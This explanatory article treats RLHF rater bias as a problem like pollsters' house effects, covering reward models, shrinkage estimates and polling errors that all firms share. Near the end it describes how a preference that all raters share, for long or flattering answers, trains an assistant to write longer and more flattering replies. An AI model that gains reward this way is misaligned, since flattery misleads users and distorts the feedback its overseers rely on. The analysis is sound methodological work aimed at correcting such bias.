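# Correcting rater bias in human feedback with poll aggregation methods

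## Human feedback and the people who give it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then adjust the first model until its answers score highly. The method became famous with ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

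Raters, the people who judge a model's answers, often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the about 40 contractors who judged answers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's researchers thought that rather high for so complex a task, but it means more than a quarter of judgements conflicted. Election forecasters have a similar problem with pollsters, some of whom consistently lean the same way, and they use statistical models to estimate each pollster's lean and subtract it. Whether this can work for raters depends on what their disagreement consists of.

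### From a judgement to a model's behaviour

Training starts from a base model, which can only continue a text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" supplies the right name and then continues with unrelated facts. Developers first train the base model on good question-and-answer pairs until it replies as an assistant would. Next they collect human judgements and fit the reward model to them. The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. In the last step, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning changes the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

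Raters need not take part in that last step, so whatever the reward model has learned from them passes to the assistant, sometimes amplified. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) works out the idealised case. Developers add a penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting point, and a number β sets how far it can move. Training then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by exp(β × the gap in their scores), so a slight preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the assistant. If two answers start out equally likely and the gap is 0.5, the odds become about 1.6 to 1 when β is 1, and nearly 150 to 1 when β is 10.

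Developers now use cheaper signals alongside human judgements for this work. In mathematics and programming, they can often check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. Elsewhere, another AI model can do the judging. Lambert estimates that an AI judgement costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. By his account, AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones in the question-and-answer stage. For preferences, he reports that academic experiments find AI judgements about as useful as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows what proportions of human and AI data they use. When the aim is to find out what people prefer, *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) counts an AI-generated label as faulty because it came from an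 AI, regardless of its content.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, and that AI judgements are the reverse. But human data can still be biased, because the average of forty contractors' ratings may represent those forty very well and still differ noticeably from what everybody else thinks.

### Comparisons, ratings and the Bradley-Terry model

Raters can score each answer on its own, which gives a rating, or choose between answers, which gives a pairwise comparison. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert illustrates both with answers about Paris. A rater might give one sentence about the city 4 out of 5, or might prefer a fuller answer to the bare word "Paris". Ratings hold more information, because a ranking can be derived from ratings but not the reverse. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* partly for that reason,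 but acknowledged that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. Most developers train on comparisons, and training usually uses only which answer won, even when raters can mark it as "much better" or "slightly better".

To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. Each answer has a score s, and the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends on the difference between the two:

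P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and no difference is large enough to give 100%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, because the difference stays the same.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For every comparison in the data, training adds up the quantity

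log(1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected))))

and adjusts the reward model to make the total as small as possible. Each record consists of a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. There is no entry for the person who chose.

Suppose the data hold 100 judgements of the same pair, 73 for A and 27 for B. Taken by itself, the pair gets a score difference of about 1, because the formula yields 73% at that difference. These judgements could have come from a hundred people who each found the choice hard and leaned towards A, from 73 people certain of A and 27 equally certain of B who would all say the same tomorrow, or from one indecisive person who gave all hundred. The scores are the same in all three cases, so the difference between them is lost. Halpern and colleagues say this approach assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noisy observations of a single truth.

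Removing raters' names from the data does not make the procedure neutral between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model fitted this way settles hidden differences, such as who the rater was, by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can score each answer independently. Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority puts A first, but B gets the highest score. A beats each rival 55% of the time, while B beats A 45% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 72.5%. Favouring the compromise answer may be desirable, but it is still a decision about whose wishes prevail, and developers who use the standard loss make that decision without having discussed it.

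In practice, reward models can depart from the theorem, which implies that two answers should get nearly equal scores when raters split evenly between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models on two sets of comparisons and found that the models favoured one answer about as firmly where raters had split as where they had agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not fix this.

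### Four sources of disagreement

A rater may misread an answer or click the wrong button. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the 2017 paper from which modern RLHF developed, accounts for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, so even a much worse option wins one comparison in twenty. Because these mistakes favour neither option, they largely cancel out over enough judgements.

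A rater's scoring habit shifts their scores in a consistent direction, so collecting more scores from the same person only repeats it. Two raters may put every set of answers in the same order while one scores from 40 to 70 and the other from 60 to 90. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, cites work that links lenient scoring to personality, particularly agreeableness and conscientiousness.

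Raters can also interpret the same instruction differently. In an example from *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), raters are told to pick the more helpful answer, and one takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may apply their own interpretation with perfect consistency, so asking them again will not expose the problem. If raters disagree for this reason, the remedy is a better instruction.

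The remaining disagreements come from differences in values. One prompt in the data of Zhang and colleagues asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some. Two attentive raters who understand the task in the same way can choose different answers because they disagree about how people may treat animals. Neither has made a mistake, so "correcting" the disagreement would mean overruling one of them.

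The four causes are hard to separate in real data. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers on which raters disagreed, which made up 39% of one dataset and 24% of the other, and sorted samples of them by cause. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. A rater might prefer short answers because of taste, their interpretation of "helpful", or being in a hurry. The researchers concluded that individual preference explains most of the disagreement and rater error little of it, but they inferred the causes from the answers, which don't show how tired the rater was.

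Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble in labelled data, which can all look alike in the finished labels: error, ambiguous instructions, items that lack the necessary information, subjectivity, and the identity of the labeller. They report that project managers often treat any low agreement as error and refuse to pay the raters, which is unfair and useless if the instructions were at fault. Their list has no separate category for scoring habits, the source that most resembles a pollster's lean.

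### Two datasets with the raters' identities

Studying rater bias requires data that record who gave each judgement. Two such datasets appear repeatedly in the research, and their designs are nearly opposite.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, in November and December 2023. The participants filled in a survey about themselves and their values and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, some on any subject they liked, some about their values and some on a matter that divides their community. Up to four models replied to the opening prompt, and the participant placed each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. This produced 68,371 scored replies, an average of fewer than fifty per participant. The participants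 were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated. A more serious drawback for separating rater bias from reply quality is that two raters hardly ever scored the same reply, because participants wrote their own prompts and the models replied live. A low score may come from a severe rater or a poor reply, and there is seldom another rater's score for the same reply to help distinguish the two.

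In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, which produced a complete set of 15,000 ratings. The scale runs from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by one about trafficking children. Raters were asked to use their own judgement in between. They rated users' requests rather than a model's answers, so the dataset bears on RLHF only indirectly. Li and colleagues also chose the prompts to be contentious, and nearly two thirds come from the middle of the range of harm they had aimed for. The rates of disagreement in PluriHarms are therefore a poor guide to disagreement about ordinary requests.

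The raters' recorded traits, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, a rater's demographic profile is a poor substitute for that rater's own record.

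### Latent quantities, priors and hierarchical models

A rater's severity is their tendency to score everything lower than other raters do. Statisticians call severity a latent quantity because we can't observe it directly and have to infer it from scores. The quality of an answer and the score s in the Bradley-Terry model are also latent quantities.

A prior is an assumption, made before looking at the data, about how probable different values of a latent quantity are. For example, a prior might put most raters within 15 points of the average and very few more than 30 points away. The more data there are, the more they change this assumption.

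A hierarchical model estimates that spread from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to fix it in advance. It treats the raters as draws from a common population and estimates their individual severities at the same time. Suppose that severities have a standard deviation of 8 points, and that a rater's single scores vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 20. A new rater has scored four answers, on average 12 points lower than other raters did. The model keeps a share n / (n + 20²/8²) of that difference, where n is the number of scores. With four scores the share is 39%, so the estimated severity is 4.7 points. With a hundred scores and the same average difference, the share is 94% and the estimate is 11.3 points. Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average in this way is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. In an earlier comparison that Xu and Jurgens cite, rater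 models that used partial pooling best balanced flexibility and accuracy on new data.

The arithmetic gives a number for each rater but doesn't establish what it means. Someone whose harm ratings run 11 points above everyone else's may habitually use the top of the scale, may understand "harmful" more broadly, or may sincerely believe that more things do harm. All three would produce the same ratings. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the kind at hand would determine it, and here more ratings of the same kind would not distinguish between the three explanations. The remaining questions are which differences a statistical model can tell apart among slips, scoring habits, interpretations and values, and what raters would have to do, besides rating more answers, for it to separate the rest.

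## How poll aggregators estimate a pollster's house effect

Two polls of the same voters in the same week rarely agree, even when both firms do everything properly. Part of the gap is sampling error, which comes from asking a thousand or so people instead of everybody. If a party's true share is p and a firm questions n people at random, 95% of such polls land within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the truth. Near 50% that is 2.6 points for a sample of 1,400 and 2.0 points for one of 2,500. Sampling errors fall on either side of the truth, differ from one poll to the next, and shrink as the sample grows.

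A house effect is the consistent deviation of one polling company (the "house") from the average of all pollsters, or from the election result when that is the reference point. More interviews don't reduce it, because the company repeats the same procedures each time. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), lists possible causes: the interview method (telephone, face to face or online), how the firm picks and weights respondents, the time of day it calls, the wording and order of its questions, and the age and sex of its interviewers. Errors common to all firms can also turn into house effects. For example, some voters hide an unpopular choice from every pollster, and De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli, in *Preelectoral Polls Variability* (2022), point out that each firm compensates in its own way and seldom publishes the details.

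Averaging polls reduces sampling error but may not reduce house effects. In Jackman's illustration, one firm finds 53% support among 1,400 people and another finds 50% among 2,500. Weighting the polls by their precision gives 51.1%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, smaller than that of either poll. But if both firms lean two points the same way, the average is also off by two points, and the narrower margin makes the wrong figure look more reliable.

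Averages can also move when opinion doesn't, because the mix of firms has changed. Strength In Numbers' *How to rig a polling average* (2025) compares two versions of a model of Donald Trump's approval rating, identical except that one leaves out house effects. At the end of June 2025, Trump's net approval (approval minus disapproval) was −9 in the version with house effects and −7 in the version without them. It turned negative in mid-February in the first version and a month later in the second.

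### Jackman's model of an Australian election

Jackman studied the 2004 Australian federal election, for which five organisations published 66 polls between mid-June and 9 October. The polls estimated the governing Coalition's share of the vote against Labor after counting minor-party voters' second preferences. The estimates ran from 42% to 54%, a wider range than the actual results of 22 elections between 1949 and 2001. Differences between the organisations accounted for 41% of the variation in the estimates.

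A gap between two polls could come from a change in opinion, a house effect or chance, and the model has a term for each. Write α(t) for the Coalition's true support on day t. Support moves as a random walk, which means that each day starts where the previous one ended and adds a small random shock:

α(t) = α(t − 1) + shock(t)

The shocks average zero. The polls determine their typical size, though Jackman rules out a standard deviation above one point a day. The result y of poll i, which firm j conducted on day t, is then

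y(i) = α(t) + δ(j) + noise(i)

Here δ(j) is the firm's house effect, and the noise is sampling error, whose size follows from the number of respondents. All firms share the same value of support on a given day, and each firm's house effect stays the same from day to day. If every firm's figures rise in the same week, the model attributes the rise to α. If one firm keeps coming in three points below polls from neighbouring days, the model attributes the gap to that firm's δ.

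The model has to estimate 114 daily levels of support, five house effects and the size of the shocks from only 66 polls. This is possible because the random walk links support on adjacent days, so the estimate for a day without polls draws on polls from the days before and after it. The polls can't determine the overall level, since adding two points to every α and subtracting two from every δ would predict the same poll results. Jackman therefore sets support on election day equal to the actual result, 52.74%. Anyone using the model before an election has to make some other assumption about the level.

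These are his estimates, in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning that a firm understated the Coalition:

| Pollster | Interviews | House effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galaxy | telephone | +0.1 | −2.0 to +1.8 |
| ACNielsen | telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.6 |
| Newspoll | telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 |
| Roy Morgan | almost all face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 |
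| ANU/ninemsn | online | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 |

The Coalition gained only about two points over the official campaign, so most of the change a reader saw from one poll to the next would have come from differences between polling companies.

Jackman is cautious about concluding from the table that telephone polls are better, because only one organisation polled online and its participants had selected themselves. Its figure of −5.7 may be due to the internet, to self-selection or to something else the organisation did, and more polls from it would not separate the three.

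### The model built with *The Economist*

American presidential elections are harder to model because they involve fifty state contests, many more polling firms, and polls that question different groups of people. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe the model they built with *The Economist*. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, write out its equations and test how it behaves.

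The model gives each poll a probability π that a respondent who chooses one of the two main candidates chooses the Democrat. It then treats the number of Democratic supporters in the sample as that many successes in n independent draws, which accounts for sampling error. The other influences add up on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds π/(1 − π). A share of 50% has a logit of 0, and near there one percentage point is worth about 0.04. Logits can take any value, so no combination of effects can push a share below 0% or above 100%. For a state poll the equation is

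logit(π) = opinion + state error + house + mode + population + adjustment + noise

| Term | What it absorbs | Which polls share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion | real support in a state on a given day | polls of that state on that day |
| State error | mistakes common to the whole industry in a state | all polls of that state |
| House | a firm's constant lean | all polls by that firm |
| Mode | effects of telephone, online or other interviewing | all polls using that mode |
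| Population | differences between likely voters, registered voters and all adults | all polls of that population |
| Adjustment | changes in which party's supporters answer polls | polls on that day by firms of one type |
| Noise | whatever went wrong in one poll beyond sampling error | none |

For a national poll, the first two terms become averages over the states, weighted by each state's expected share of the national vote.

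Opinion follows a random walk, as in Jackman's model, but the states' walks are correlated, so a poll in one state also shifts the estimate for similar states. The forecasters run the walk backwards from election day. They set a prior for that day based on the economy, the president's approval rating and past results, and the polls then move the estimate away from it.

The adjustment term accounts for changes in who answers polls. If one candidate has a bad week, discouraged supporters may stop answering the phone. A firm that weights its sample to a fixed balance of party supporters will then show little change, while a firm that doesn't will show a slump, even if nobody has changed their mind. Because the term enters the equation for only one of the two types of firm, its size can be estimated from the gap between them. Han and colleagues report that the 2024 version replaced it with a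 term for sponsorship, which reflects the expectation that a poll paid for by one party will favour that party.

The state errors are the hardest to estimate from polls because every firm polling in the state shares them. The model assumes they average zero but allows for the polls to all be off in the same direction. About 2.5 points of uncertainty about the polls' common error remain even on election day, according to *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024).

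If true support in a state is 50%, opinion contributes 0. Suppose a firm's house effect adds 0.08, its telephone interviewing and its restriction to likely voters each subtract 0.04, and the state error adds 0.04. The total is 0.04, so the firm should find about 51%, give or take sampling error. The firm's house effect is worth about two points, but the other terms partly offset it, so it is hard to detect from this poll alone. The model can estimate it only because other polls combine the same terms differently. Other firms also telephone likely voters, and this firm may sometimes poll all adults. The forecast uses only the opinion term.

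The model can attribute an effect to the wrong term. Han and colleagues fitted it to polls from the 2016 campaign, up to two weeks before the vote, when the polls were more favourable to the Democrat than the prior was. When they changed a setting to make it harder for all states to move together, the estimated mode and population effects grew, although nothing about telephone interviews had changed. Those terms could also shift polls across the whole country, so they absorbed part of the conflict between the polls and the prior. Han and colleagues call this misattribution, and conclude that a forecaster needs information beyond the polls to prevent it. The estimate for a term called "mode" or "house" may therefore not measure the effect of the interviewing mode or the polling house.

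### How much of a deviation to remove

A firm whose first poll comes in three points high may have a house effect of three points, or it may have had an unlucky sample. Partial pooling, which the previous section applied to a rater's severity, estimates how much of the deviation is due to the firm's house effect.

Suppose there are enough other polls to treat true support as known, and let d be the average deviation of one firm's polls from it. Let h be the firm's true house effect. Two variances matter. T is the variance of true house effects between pollsters, and V is the variance that chance leaves in this firm's average deviation. If house effects follow a normal distribution around zero, and d follows one around h, the logarithm of the probability of h given d is, apart from a constant,

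−h²/(2T) − (d − h)²/(2V)

The first part makes large house effects improbable, and the second makes values far from the data improbable. The best compromise is where the slope of the whole expression is zero, which happens when h/T = (d − h)/V. Solving for h gives

h = w × d, with w = T/(T + V)

Among firms with equally precise averages, the observed deviations have a total variance of T + V. Real differences between firms account for T, so the weight w is the share of the variance due to those differences.

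Forecasters can set T from experience or estimate it from all the firms together. If the average deviations of many firms have a variance of 4.5, and chance alone would produce 2.25, they estimate T as the remaining 2.25. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the value *The Economist*'s forecasters assumed for house effects in 2020.

Heidemanns and colleagues started from an error of 3 points for a single poll, based on past elections. That is nearly twice the error expected from randomly sampling 1,000 people, because polls also have errors that don't come from sampling. The variance of a single poll's error is therefore 9, and averaging n polls with independent errors reduces it to 9/n. With T = 2.25, the weight becomes n/(n + 4).

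Suppose a firm's polls run three points high on average. After one poll, the weight is 20% and the estimated house effect is +0.6. After four polls, V is 2.25, the weight is 50%, and the estimate is +1.5. After sixteen, V is about 0.56, the weight is 80%, and the estimate is +2.4. A published figure of 53% would be corrected to 51.5% after four polls and to 50.6% after sixteen.

The same calculation gives the remaining uncertainty, a variance of w × V. After four polls, the 95% interval for the house effect runs from −0.6 to +3.6 points, so the firm may have no lean. After sixteen polls, it runs from +1.1 to +3.7. Most firms' positions in a ranking by estimated house effect reflect a good deal of noise.

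Working aggregators use similar formulas. In its 2026 forecast of congressional elections, the polling site FiftyPlusOne keeps n/(n + 5) of a firm's average deviation, which amounts to assuming that one poll's variance is five times the variance between firms. For a firm with 50 polls, it keeps 91%. The forecast also lets a firm's lean differ in a particular contest, but keeps only n/(n + 20) of that extra difference, or 9% if it was measured from two polls. The site reasons that a firm's lean is mostly the same wherever it polls.

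Because true support isn't known in advance, Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's site, measures each firm's deviation from an average of the polls. It then corrects the polls, recalculates the average, and repeats these steps until further rounds bring no improvement. Without the repetition, a firm with many polls and a strong lean would pull the average towards itself, making its own lean look smaller.

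Estimates can also shrink towards a value other than zero. For questions about which party people will vote for, Silver Bulletin assumes that a poll with a partisan sponsor favours the sponsor's side by about 1.7 points on the margin between the parties. If m is this starting value, d is the firm's observed deviation and w is the weight given to that deviation, the estimate is m + w × (d − m). If a partisan firm's polls deviate by three points towards the sponsor's side and the weight is one half, the estimated lean is about 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 when shrinking towards zero.

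Jackman's model, by comparison, shrinks house effects very little, because it gives them a prior standard deviation of 7.5 points. If sampling were the only source of noise and true support were known, the house effect estimated from a single poll of 1,400 people would be 97% of the poll's deviation from true support. Such a wide prior lets the data determine the estimate for firms that have polled often, but it would be very risky for a firm with one or two polls.

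Shrinkage has the drawback that a firm with few polls and a large lean will look nearly neutral. De Stefano and colleagues found small house effects for the Italian firm Ipsos in 2006, but warn that this may only reflect how few polls it had published. They could be more confident that Tecnè had the smallest house effects of 2013, because it had published two to four times as many polls as its rivals.

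### How large house effects are

In *The Economist*'s model of the 2020 campaign polls, house effects ranged from about two points in favour of Joe Biden to three in favour of Donald Trump, and most were within one point of zero. The forecasters saw no reason to blame political bias for most of them, since firms that reach fewer than one in ten of the people they contact have to make many choices about how to adjust their samples.

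Other estimates look larger, partly because some measure a single share and others measure the margin between two sides. A poll that puts one candidate a point too high and the other a point too low is off by two points on the margin. Strength In Numbers considers a house effect of two or three points on a single share typical, or four to six on the margin. In its model, InsiderAdvantage overstated the share of Americans approving of Trump by about five points. FiftyPlusOne reports house effects of up to six or seven points on the margin, or about three on a single share.

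Jackman's −5.7 looks like an outlier because he measured it against an election result. His five house effects average −2.8. Measured against that average, they would range from about −2.9 to +2.9, similar to the range in the United States.

De Stefano and colleagues modelled polls from the Italian general elections of 2006, 2008 and 2013 to compare house effects with everything else that makes polls differ. Unlike Jackman, they left out the election results. Differences between firms were about as large as the variation between polls from the same firm, or larger. They were especially large in 2013, when new parties had appeared. Firms commonly weight their samples by how respondents voted last time, and past votes are a poor guide to support for a party that didn't exist then.

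For the 2013 election, with fourteen pollsters and eight parties, De Stefano and colleagues also let house effects change over time. The firms grew more alike as the vote approached, though the trend was clear for only three of the eight parties. Undecided voters may have made up their minds, leaving less for each firm to adjust. Or pollsters may have looked at one another's figures and adjusted their own to match more closely, which is the explanation the paper's conclusion favours. In that case, smaller house effects are not evidence of better polls, and a model that treats the polls as independent will be too confident in their average.

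### Why the method works for polls

A house effect is the difference between a firm's figure and what other firms would have found, so the model needs other firms to have measured the same thing. Pre-election polls mostly meet this requirement, because they ask how a defined electorate would vote, at dates close enough together for the random walk to account for changes in opinion between them. Where firms define the quantity differently, the house effect includes that difference. In Australia, firms assigned minor-party voters to the two main parties in different ways, and Newspoll's house effect was twice as large on the two-party share as on voters' first choices.

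The firms don't all have to poll the same races. FiftyPlusOne compares each firm with the average in every race the firm polls, then combines those differences across races. A firm that polls Ohio and Texas can therefore help calibrate another that polls Texas and Maine. This works only where several firms poll the same race. In the PRISM data, hardly any two raters scored the same reply, so almost none of these comparisons are possible.

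A firm's house effect is much easier to estimate from sixteen polls than from one, provided that the firm keeps using the same methods. Jackman contacted all five organisations to check that they hadn't changed their procedures during the campaign. A firm that switched from telephone to online interviews halfway through would have two house effects, and the model's estimate would fall somewhere between them.

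Poll percentages also mean the same thing for every firm. If one firm finds 52% and another 50%, the first found two more supporters in every hundred people, so subtracting two points from its next poll is a sensible correction. A score of 70 out of 100 can mean different things to different raters, and a rater who only picks the better of two answers gives no number to subtract from.

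## Errors that all pollsters or all raters share

Comparing pollsters can show that one firm's figures run higher than another's, but not that every firm's figures are too high. The election result eventually reveals an error that all pollsters share. No similar result shows which of two AI answers was better, so an error that all raters share can go unnoticed indefinitely.

### Why the zero point must come from outside

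Polls alone couldn't fix the overall level of support in Jackman's model. We can add any number c to support on every day, α(t), and subtract it from every firm's house effect, δ(j), without changing the expected results:

(α(t) + c) + (δ(j) − c) = α(t) + δ(j)

More polls don't help, because c cancels in every one of them. It also cancels when we subtract one firm's house effect from another's, or one day's support from another day's, so we can still use the polls to determine the differences between firms and the changes in opinion.

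An analyst needs an extra assumption or outside data to fix the level. Requiring the house effects to sum to zero assumes that the average pollster is unbiased. A prior centred on zero makes the same assumption less strictly. Jackman instead used an election result, which fixes the level without that assumption.

Suppose five firms poll the same voters and true support is 48%. Leave sampling error aside.

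| Poll result | House effect, measured from the average | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −2 | +2 |
| 51% | −1 | +3 |
| 52% | 0 | +4 |
| 53% | +1 | +5 |
| 54% | +2 | +6 |

The house effects sum to zero, as required. Subtracting them turns all five results into 52%, so the polls agree, but their average is still four points too high. The correction also moved the most accurate poll two points further from the truth.

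### How large shared polling errors are

Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level American elections for president, senator or governor between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error was 3.5 points on the Republican's share of the two-party vote, about twice what most published margins of error implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls, but only 73% of Senate polls.

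Over all these elections, the polls favoured neither party. Individual polls might have been noisier than sampling theory predicts, or the polls in each election might have shared an error whose direction varied between elections. To test whether extra noise was enough to explain the errors, the researchers simulated polls with twice the theoretical variance and no shared error. The simulated averages were much closer to the election results than the real averages were, particularly in races for senator and governor, so extra noise could not be the whole explanation.

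Their model estimated the average absolute shared error at 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. Polls of different offices in the same state also tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50, so a forecaster can't treat polls for governor as an independent check on polls for the Senate.

Shared error limits how much averaging can help. If the shared error has variance B, and each poll also has an independent error with variance E, the average of n polls has an error variance of B + E/n. Setting B and E both to 2.5² roughly reproduces the figures above, with a typical error of 3.5 points for one poll. Averaging 25 polls reduces this to 2.5 points, and adding more polls barely reduces it further. If all of the error were independent, averaging 25 polls would reduce it to 0.7 points.

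Some of this apparent error may be real change in opinion between the poll and the vote. In *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2023) modeled opinion as a random walk that ends at the election result, whereas Shirani-Mehr and colleagues allowed only a straight-line trend. They concluded that the earlier method exaggerated shared errors by about 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races. They still found that polls overstated Democratic support by about two points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Their estimates of the polls' excess noise fell much further, to between a third and a half of the earlier figure in presidential races, so shared error makes up more of the remaining error.

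The direction of the error changes across later elections. The figures for 2016 to 2024 come from *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). The figure for 2026 comes from Morris (2026), *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, and uses polling averages instead of single polls. All the figures are errors in the margin between the parties, not in one party's share.

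| Election | Average error on the margin | Party the polls overstated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 3.1 | Democrats |
| 2018 | 0.1 | Democrats |
| 2020 | 4.6 | Democrats |
| 2022 | 0.6 | Republicans |
| 2024 | 2.7 | Democrats |
| 2026 | 3.5 | Republicans |

A forecaster who had subtracted the 2024 error from the 2026 polls would have missed by more than six points instead of 3.5. Past elections indicate how large a shared error may be, which helps forecasters set a realistic margin of uncertainty, but they are a poor guide to the error's direction.

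Polls err together because firms have trouble reaching the same people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. In *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019) examined another common practice, splitting undecided voters between the two main candidates, either evenly or in proportion to their existing support. If 5% are undecided and four in five of them end up choosing the same candidate, an even split understates that candidate by 1.5 points in every poll. About 5% were still undecided in the last week of the 2016 campaign, compared with 3% to 4% in the previous three elections, and Bon and colleagues attribute a sizeable part of that year's larger error to undecided voters.

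The polls' shared error in 2026 probably came from misjudging turnout. Morris, who runs Strength In Numbers, found that people in its September and October polls who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14, while the final polls averaged only about 9. He concludes that good polls reached the right people but pollsters' turnout models weighted them wrongly, and that the models relying most on past voting did worst. One pollster's data can't exclude other causes, such as Trump voters who had switched sides being reluctant to answer surveys. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) confirms that the polls generally understated the Democrats' lead. Many firms had begun weighting their samples by party or past vote after underestimating Trump's support, and *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*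 (Rothschild, 2026) raises the possibility that these corrections contributed to the new error.

Rothschild's figures also show that correcting polls toward the average can make an accurate outlier less accurate. The firm AtlasIntel had the Democrats ahead by 14.1 points in its final poll, while Silver Bulletin's average had them ahead by 8.9. AtlasIntel was almost exactly right, but a model that used the average as its reference point would have counted some of this five-point gap as the firm's house effect and subtracted it.

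Han and colleagues used the 2016 polls to test the assumption in *The Economist*'s model that shared error averages zero. When they set the model to assume that polls favoured the Democrat by about one point, her chances fell in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which Trump won, and the Electoral College forecast changed substantially. The forecast moved less in states that already leaned Democratic based on the economy and past results. Han and colleagues conclude that a headline forecast such as an 80% chance of victory can depend heavily on the assumption of zero, which nobody can check from that campaign's polls.

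### A preference that all raters share

The same ambiguity affects raters' scores. A rater's tilt is their extra liking or dislike for one feature of answers, such as length. Suppose rater j gives answer a the score

q(a) + t(j) × L(a) + noise

Here q(a) is the quality of answer a, L(a) is its length in hundreds of words, and t(j) is rater j's tilt, the number of points the rater adds per hundred words. If we add c × L(a) to the quality of every answer and subtract c from every rater's tilt, the expected scores stay the same, so we can identify only the differences between raters' tilts.

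Suppose five raters add 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points for every hundred words. A model that measures tilt from the pool's average will estimate their tilts as −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, and will count the remaining four points per hundred words as quality. If two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the longer one will score eight points higher after correction. An assistant trained on those scores learns to write long answers. The same argument applies to flattery, with L(a) measuring how much an answer praises or agrees with the user.

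Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements between raters by cause, and length stood out because the raters differed about it. If all the raters had shared the same preference for length, it would have caused no disagreements to sort. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that they are right. Likewise, the swing-state polls of 2024 were unusually consistent, but polls that year still overstated support for the Democrats. AAPOR attributes the consistency to the wide use of political weighting rather than to firms copying one another.

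An analyst could estimate the pool's average tilt toward long answers by assuming that long answers are on average no better than short ones. But if long answers contain more useful information, the correction would also remove credit they deserve.

Measuring only changes removes some shared errors. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a constant shared error cancels when someone tracks a candidate's support over time. A developer who has the same raters score two versions of an assistant can likewise ignore their shared severity, because it lowers both averages equally. But a shared preference for longer answers doesn't cancel if the new version writes longer ones.

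### What could replace the election result

An election result is a good reference point because it measures what the polls were meant to measure, for all candidates at once. Developers have partial substitutes, and which ones they can use depends on the question.

They can add test items whose correct order they already know. To measure a shared bias toward length, they could pad correct answers with a hundred words of repetition and have raters score both versions. If the padded versions score four points higher on average, the pool's average bias is about four points per hundred words. To measure a shared preference for flattery, they could compare scores for an answer that corrects a user's false claim and one that politely accepts it. If the effect varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 10 points, testing a hundred items gives the average effect with a standard error of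 one point.

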